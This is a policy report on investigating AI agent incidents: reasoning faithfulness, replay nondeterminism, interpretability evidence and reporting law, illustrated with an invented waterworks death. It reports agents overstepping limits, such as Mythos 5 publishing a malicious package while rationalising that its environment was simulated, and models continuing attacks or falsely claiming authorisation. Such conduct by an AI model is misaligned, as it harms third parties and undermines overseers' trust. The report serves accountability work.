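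The range is so wide that a rate measured on one model is a poor guide to the rate for another. The measurement is also uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Investigators need the full reasoning as well as the final answer. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though answers may omit it because they are shorter. AISI had access to the unsummarised reasoning of every model it analysed, but an outside investigator may not get the same access.

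Hint tests may underestimate how faithful agents' reasoning is. A model can copy a suggested answer without writing anything down, but it may need to write out its reasoning to complete a long task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

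Before Mythos 5 published its malicious package, it spent hundreds of steps trying email providers and looking for a phone number. It probably needed its written reasoning to keep track of what had failed, but it could have carried out every step without claiming that the internet was simulated. An agent's reasoning is therefore likely to be better evidence of what it planned than of why it treated the plan as acceptable.

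Anthropic's internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. To test whether the model's written reasoning affected its actions, Anthropic reran it from that point and supplied the opening of its next piece of reasoning. The model stopped in every rerun when the opening stated that the environment was real, in none when it stated that the environment was simulated, and in 14 percent when the opening was neutral. The written text influenced the model's actions, but the experiment can't show whether the original reasoning had left out other influences.

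Investigators can also question a paused model, but it writes its answers after the event, and they depend on how the questions are worded. In 75 percent of cases, Opus 4.7 answered that it was authorised to access the company's system. When Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's system, the model changed its answer every time and wrote that its actions were not permitted. Mythos 5 was less consistent. When it wrote that it might be causing harm, investigators asked why it was continuing. It retracted the statement in 56 percent of these cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent.

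Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either kind of evidence, because both come from the model under investigation. They add that they could not have understood AISI's incident at all without the chain of thought.

### Why identical prompts can give different text

Investigators can replay a run without relying on the model's own account, but reproducing the run exactly is hard. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally picks one at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often. Engineers can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software always pick the likeliest token. Even then, the same prompt often produces different text.

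The reason is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. The chips that run language models keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects their results.

That order can depend on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from several users together, and its software divides long sums among the chip's processors differently depending on the number of requests. One user's answer can therefore change because other people are using the service, even though no information passes between them.

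*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, measured the effect. Researchers gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". The model bases each token on the text before it, so a tiny rounding difference that changes one token can also change later ones. In an agent's run, it could lead to a different command.

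The researchers fixed the problem by rewriting the operations that add long lists of numbers, so that they added them in the same order however many requests the server was handling. All 1,000 texts were then identical, though a different chip or software version could still change the output. The fix also made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, a batch of requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two fixed versions, which the company had not fully optimised.

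Rounding may also slightly distort hint tests. Young ran the models at temperature 0 but through an outside service, so rounding rather than the hint may have changed a few answers.

### What to save for a replay

An exact replay requires more than an agent's log, even one that includes the full context, the settings and the random seed. Investigators would also need:

- the model's weights, in the numerical format used at the time
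- the software that ran the model, its version and the type of chip
- the number of requests the server was processing together, unless its software adds numbers in a fixed order

An exact match would be strong evidence that the saved model and settings were the ones in use during the incident. On an ordinary server, a mismatch could come from either rounding or the wrong model version.

To find a cause, investigators usually need to know how often a behavior occurs across reruns more than they need to reproduce the incident exactly, and the number of reruns limits what they can conclude. If a warning reduces attacks to zero in 25 reruns, the true rate could still be about 11 percent, because a model that attacks at that rate would produce 25 clean reruns about one time in 20. A small set of reruns can therefore reveal a large effect, but it can't show that the danger is gone.

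Investigators also need the original model, because a newer one is a poor substitute, but the developer may have retired it by the time anyone discovers the harm. Anthropic reran nine models from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing malicious software. Mythos 5 held back from the next step in about 23 percent of reruns, while Opus 5 held back in all of them. If only Opus 5 had been available, investigators might have thought the original decision was extremely unusual. For the same reason, replaying Adam Raine's conversations would require GPT-4o as OpenAI ran it at the time, even if a court heard the case years later.

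Storing a model's weights is cheap. A trillion weights of 2 bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which would cost about $40 a month to store at an illustrative 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Keeping old software and suitable chips working is harder. The stored copy also needs protection, because a model that can break into real systems would be valuable to thieves.

A rule that required developers to keep the weights of only released models would miss some incidents. Two of the four models in Anthropic's incidents were an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. Developers produce many such versions, so it might be reasonable to keep only those that have acted as agents with access to outside systems or that developers meant to isolate from such systems. The second group matters because Anthropic had intended all four of its test environments to be offline. A developer could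 give an auditor a hash of the weights when it first used the model, so that outsiders could later check the saved copy.

### Probes, features and circuits

One way interpretability researchers look for meaning in a model's activations is with a probe, a simple classifier trained on examples with known answers. For example, they could record activations while a model reads output from real and simulated systems, then train a probe to tell the two apart. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* describes a typical design. The researchers took activations from every layer at the end of the text, reduced each set to 50 numbers, fitted a standard statistical classifier and tested it on examples held back from training.

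Probes can work well when researchers know the right answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), as summarised in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), tested whether probes could predict when a model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as an AI monitor that read the entire chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. This suggests that activations can contain evidence of an influence that the text does not make clear.

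A probe can detect information that the model never uses. If a probe indicated that an agent's activations differed between real and simulated systems, investigators would still have to find out whether that difference affected the agent's actions.

In feature analysis, researchers train a second program to break the model's activations down into many recurring patterns, called features, without choosing a concept in advance. They name each feature after the kind of text that activates it. They can then suppress or strengthen a feature and see whether the model behaves differently, which is a but-for test inside the model. But the names are interpretations, and a feature named "deception" may also respond to fiction about lying.

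Circuit tracing follows how earlier features influence later ones until the model produces a token. The result is a graph of boxes and arrows, like the ones investigators draw in Why-Because Analysis. Circuit tracing works best for explaining a single short output. An agent may write hundreds of thousands of tokens, so investigators would first have to decide which few to trace.

### Interpretability in Anthropic's investigation

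Anthropic mainly used two other tools to investigate its incidents. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns activations into a paragraph describing, in ordinary language, what they seem to represent. Anthropic warns that NLAs can confabulate, producing plausible descriptions of things that are not there. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word.

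Investigators used both to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down.

| Tool | What investigators examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-lens | Sentences that called the environment simulated | Signals for words such as "probably" at 11.6 percent of token positions, against 8.2 percent in a matched comparison |
| NLA | 234 actions whose reasoning called the environment simulated | A signal that it was real in 44 (19 percent) |
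| NLA | 2,430 answers that called the model's actions harmless and its environment simulated | A repeated signal of rationalisation in 103 (4 percent) |

The results point in the same direction, but they are weak. The T-lens difference is small, and Anthropic gives no matched comparison for the 19 percent figure. Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation for the rationalisation signals. The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the NLA's description of it as building a justification may only have described that text.

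Anthropic also asked its internal research model what it would do if it knew the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model indicated that it would not proceed, but it continued anyway in 210 of them. NLAs showed a repeated signal of rationalisation in 10 of those 210. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This comparison may not mean much, because if it involved only the other 15 answers, the same rate would be expected to produce fewer than one signal.

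Nobody knows in which cases the model had unstated doubts, so these percentages are not success rates. Anthropic called the findings inconclusive on their own.

### Storing activations or recomputing them

Recording every activation while an agent works would be expensive. A model with 80 layers, each producing 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, would generate about 1.3 megabytes of activations per token. A run of 400,000 tokens would need about 0.5 terabytes, compared with 1.6 megabytes for its text. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing the activations for a million runs would cost about $10.5 million a month, while storing the text would cost about $32.

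Saving the text and the model, then recomputing the activations for the few runs under investigation, takes much less storage than saving activations for every run. Investigators feed the model the recorded tokens and save the activations as it processes them. Because the model doesn't have to write the text again, this avoids the problem that Thinking Machines found. Rounding can still cause small differences in the activations, but it can't change the text. Investigators need the exact context at each step, including any summaries.

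### Whether to require interpretability evidence

The best argument for requiring this evidence is that models increasingly recognise simulated replays. In AISI's large simulated test, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their incident replays because they could not be confident in its results. Recomputed activations avoid this problem because they come from the replies the agent received during the real incident. They might also help investigators tell whether an agent missed a warning or noticed it and continued, since its actions can be identical in both cases.

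For now, though, behavioural replay gives more useful answers. Anthropic edited transcripts and found that a notice about permission deterred Opus 4.7, and that a way to abandon the task stopped an internal Anthropic model. Developers can act on both findings, and neither required decoding activations. Replays are imperfect too, and Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But it has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as reruns with and without a warning.

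Requiring developers to produce interpretability findings would give them more control over the evidence. Outsiders can't compute a model's activations without its weights, so a company could choose the tool, the layer and the passages that suited its case. A court or regulator would have little basis for judging the result unless the tool's error rate had been measured on models with deliberately planted flaws.

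It would be more useful to require developers to preserve the model, its settings and the exact text, and to give independent investigators secure access to them. Investigators could run replays immediately and recompute the activations later, when better tools exist, but they can do neither if the developer deletes the weights.

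## Who must report AI incidents, to whom and with what evidence

A developer can preserve a model and its logs for investigators only if it learns of an incident before it deletes them. The news may have to pass through several companies to reach the developer, and reporting laws determine which of them must pass it on. By late 2026, reporting duties for AI developers were in force in the EU and California, and New York's were due to begin on 1 January 2027.

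### An invented death at a waterworks

Suppose a water company disinfects its water with chlorine gas and uses an AI agent to manage maintenance. It bought the agent from a software firm, which built it on another company's model. On 1 March, a technician writes that gas detector 4 has been calibrated and detector 14 is still overdue. The agent misreads the note and closes the job for detector 14. Two days later chlorine leaks, detector 14 stays silent, and a worker dies. The water company blames a worn sensor. On 24 March, three weeks after the death, an engineer looking through old jobs sees that the agent closed the detector 14 job by mistake.

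At that point only the water company knows about both the death and the mistake. The software firm has the scaffold's logs, and the model's developer may have a copy of the text the model received, but neither has a reason to check them. In the United States, employers must report a death at work to safety regulators within eight hours. On 3 March, the company could honestly have reported a gas leak and a faulty detector.

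Four sets of rules might require someone to report the agent's part in the death.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Developer of a frontier model | Large developer of a frontier model |
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights; mass harm; some deception of the developer | Much the same as California |
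| Deadline for a death | 10 days | 10 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National regulator, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Logs | Separate articles require storage for at least six months and access on request | Keep documentation of the incident for five years | No duty to keep or submit them | No duty to keep or submit them |
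| What the public sees | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual report from the new office |

### When the EU's ten days begin

Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where it happened. The Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, so the agent's malfunction would still count even though the detector was silent. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft guidance on the article gives misclassifications and unexpected behaviour as examples of malfunctions, and a misread note fits that description.

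The agent also has to count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, and the European Union's July 2026 amendments include any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The software firm could argue that its agent only improves efficiency, as the hospital might about its purchasing agent, but that would be hard to maintain after a missed calibration had contributed to a death.

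A provider must report a death as soon as it suspects that its system was a cause, and no later than ten days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident. The water company knew about the death on 3 March. But a death is a serious incident under the Act only if an AI system contributed to it, so the sensible reading is that the ten days begin on 24 March. The table assumes that the model's developer deletes text after 30 days, as Anthropic did by default in 2025.

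| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The agent closes the job |
| 3 March | The worker dies |
| 24 March | The engineer notices, and the ten days begin |
| 31 March | The developer deletes its copy of the text |
| 3 April | The software firm's report is due |

The developer's copy is deleted three days before the deadline. The Act's six-month storage duty would not prevent this, because neither the software firm nor the water company controls that copy. The deadline also runs from when the deployer learns of the incident, so if the water company waited two weeks to tell the software firm, the firm would miss the deadline before it had heard about the incident.

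The firm may submit an incomplete first report, but it must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. For example, it could not rewrite the agent's instructions to see whether the mistake went away. This rule only partly protects the configuration record because it applies to the system's provider. The model's developer is a different company and might retire the model that same week for unrelated reasons.

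A provider that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

For now, these rules have little practical effect. Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026. The July amendments left it unchanged but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems (until 2 December 2027 for uses such as water supply), the deployer's duty to inform the provider, and the authorities' right to request logs. If the worker had died in 2026, the software firm would probably not have had to report the death. The Act required the guidance by August 2025, but Latvia's central bank still listed it as a draft after the amendments.

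For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so a stroke after surgery with a system like TruDi would be reported under the EU's medical device rules.

### What the model's developer owes the AI Office

Another part of the Act already requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the code's deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

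The code calls for more evidence of cause than the other three sets of rules do. A report should give the chain of events, the model's part in it, and a root cause analysis that covers the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The company must keep its documentation for five years, but this doesn't recover text it deleted before it heard of the incident.

In the waterworks case, the developer's ten days begin when the developer learns that its model was involved. The Act will require the water company to tell the software firm, but it does not expressly require the software firm to tell the developer. If the software firm told the developer on 2 April, the developer would have to explain the model's mistake without its own copy of the note the model had misread.

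The duty has had one prominent test, the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, and argues that it had to do so but that future incidents may escape the duty. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The reports the Commission had already received probably did not give it a full count, since it had to ask for the number.

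### Why California and New York would miss this death

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It calls a reportable event a critical safety incident and recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
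- Loss of control of a model causes a death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The agent at the waterworks misread a note while doing its assigned job. That is hard to describe as a loss of control, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, so nobody would have to report it. On the published facts, Anthropic's four incidents and the AISI incident do not seem to qualify either. They injured nobody, and the fake identities in AISI's test deceived an outside maintainer rather than the model's developer.

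Even a reportable incident would produce little evidence. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will see only the annual summary.

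New York's law, as amended in 2026, uses a similar definition but sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. Reporting that soon gives investigators a good chance of finding logs intact, but the definition covers few events, and the law would not have produced a report from the waterworks.

### Near misses

Suppose the technician had spotted the closed job on 2 March and calibrated the detector before the leak. The agent would have made the same mistake, and the evidence would have been one day old instead of three weeks old, but none of the four sets of rules would clearly have required a report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that Article 73 has the same limit for security flaws. A flaw like EchoLeak falls outside the article unless it leads to one of the listed harms.

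The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, calls such events hazards, which it defines as events that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Its common reporting framework, published in 2025, has 29 criteria, most of them optional, which describe the harm, the people affected, and the AI system and its task. The European Commission (2025) wrote in its draft guidance that it wants to align EU reporting with this framework "wherever possible". Shared fields would let regulators in different countries recognise the same fault, but would not explain it, because a form that describes an agent's task in general terms has no field for the note the agent misread.

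### Reports designed for agents

*Beyond Predictable Paths*, published in September 2026, proposes fields for reports on incidents involving AI agents. Its two lead authors drew on contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry. They argue that a report should describe the incident's whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of reasoning, tool use and memory access that ends in harm, because an agent's failure is not confined to a single answer, as a simpler AI system's may be.

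The proposal's most useful idea is to record separately what the designers allowed and what happened. The table applies this idea to the waterworks, with invented details.

| Subject | By design | In the event |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A supervisor approves every closed job | The supervisor approved 60 jobs with one click |
| Tools | The agent can read notes, close jobs and order calibrations | It read one note and closed one job |
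| Other agents | A second agent compares closed jobs with calibration records | The second agent was offline |

A report based only on the design would show two safeguards between the agent and the detector, but neither worked in this version of the event.

Pustozerova and colleagues also want a report to include everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, the source of any outside data, and the chain of people and agents that passed on the task. They focus on attacks, and these additions would help investigators find where an attacker got in. They suggest that the description could also cover incidents an agent causes without an attacker, such as the 2026 attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

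The list comes from expert opinion. The paper reports no test of it on real incidents and leaves open which fields should be mandatory. One listed field, the agent's authentication tokens, poses the same security risk in a report as in a log. An identifier for each token would usually be enough.

Ezell and colleagues would put less in the report itself and leave more for investigators to request. The report would include the exact model and system version and a description of each tool, with its version and what it lets the agent do. The developer would keep a change log for every new version. To show why this matters, they cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator who knew only that the model was GPT-4o could not have connected its behaviour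 with that update.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause an incident at a company to force its secrets into a detailed report. They suggest that standardised reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough to avoid identifying individual companies. Such reports would suit published statistics but would be a poor basis for finding a cause. In the TruDi reports, the written description was where a surgeon could explain what the screen had shown. A company could send the full account to investigators and publish only the categories.

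### The case for an independent investigator

Under all four sets of rules, the company whose product was involved usually writes the first account of the cause. The NTSB could check such accounts after the Tempe and BlueCruise crashes, but AI incidents outside transport have no comparable investigator.

An AI investigator modelled on the NTSB could demand records but would not assign blame. It could also order companies to stop deleting records, and an order on 24 March would have reached the model's developer a week before its copy of the text was due to be deleted. When a fault involved several companies and none had all the logs, the investigator could trace it across them. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. Companies might tell such an investigator more than they would tell an agency that can fine them. Pustozerova and colleagues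 cite European aviation law, which requires reports but protects the people who make them and requires identifying details to be removed.

The AI Office already has many of the necessary powers. Under the July 2026 amendments it can order a company to retain data and give access to its systems. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff, and it can appoint outside experts. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on a company that refuses an inspection. But these powers mainly cover systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. They exclude safety components in critical infrastructure, so they would not cover the waterworks. They are also meant to establish whether a company broke the Act. If an agent met every legal requirement but misread a note,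 an inspector looking for violations might have nothing to report.

The United States briefly had something closer to an independent investigator for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, examined major incidents but could not punish anyone or compel evidence. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examined how hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read officials' email. Microsoft had published a probable explanation for the theft of the key but had no evidence for it, and corrected the statement in March 2024 after repeated questions from the board. Nobody established how the hackers got the key. The board improved the public account without a subpoena, but only because Microsoft cooperated. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

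### Objections

Few people know how to investigate an AI agent, and many of them work for the companies an investigator would examine. The FDA's loss of AI specialists in 2025 suggests that a public agency would struggle to keep such people. The NTSB borrows engineers from manufacturers, which helps but gives those companies influence over the work. AISI's replays are more encouraging because a public body produced detailed findings about another organisation's model, though AISI had unusual access and had run the test itself.

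Companies would also object on privacy and trade-secret grounds, as they do to keeping complete logs. A published account of an attack could teach others to repeat it. An investigator can publish its reasoning without the underlying text, but then readers have to trust the investigator. That is still better than trusting the company, because the investigator has less to gain from a particular answer.

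Courts and existing agencies already do some of this work. In the Raine case, the judge has the full transcripts, and a second investigation might duplicate the court's work or influence a jury. At the waterworks, a safety inspector would be investigating anyway. But courts are slow, and the order that grouped the ChatGPT cases paused new disputes over evidence. A workplace inspector who knows a lot about chlorine may not know how a scaffold shortens a note. The inspector could call in the AI investigator for that part, without a separate inquiry into the whole accident.

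The small number of known deaths is a better reason for caution, because a large permanent agency might have little to do. Nobody died in the agent attacks of 2026. An investigator would also add less in cases like Adam Raine's, where much of the dispute is about what a person would otherwise have done. But a death is counted only if someone notices that AI was involved. Until 24 March, every official record of the waterworks death would have described a gas leak. A small unit inside an existing safety agency could start by investigating near misses and grow if the number of serious cases increased. That would cost less than a new agency and give staff practice before a disaster.

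### Auditors and bills in the United States

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement carries out the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could make later investigations easier by picking an agent's run at random and checking whether the company can produce the run's full text, settings and model version. Whether auditors do this will depend on the standards. The companies hire the auditors themselves, and the agreement would not cover the software firm or the water company in the invented case.

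Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would affect incident evidence most directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see records without waiting for a report. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. More injured people could then sue and obtain logs through discovery, but the threat of lawsuits would give companies another reason to delete logs early.
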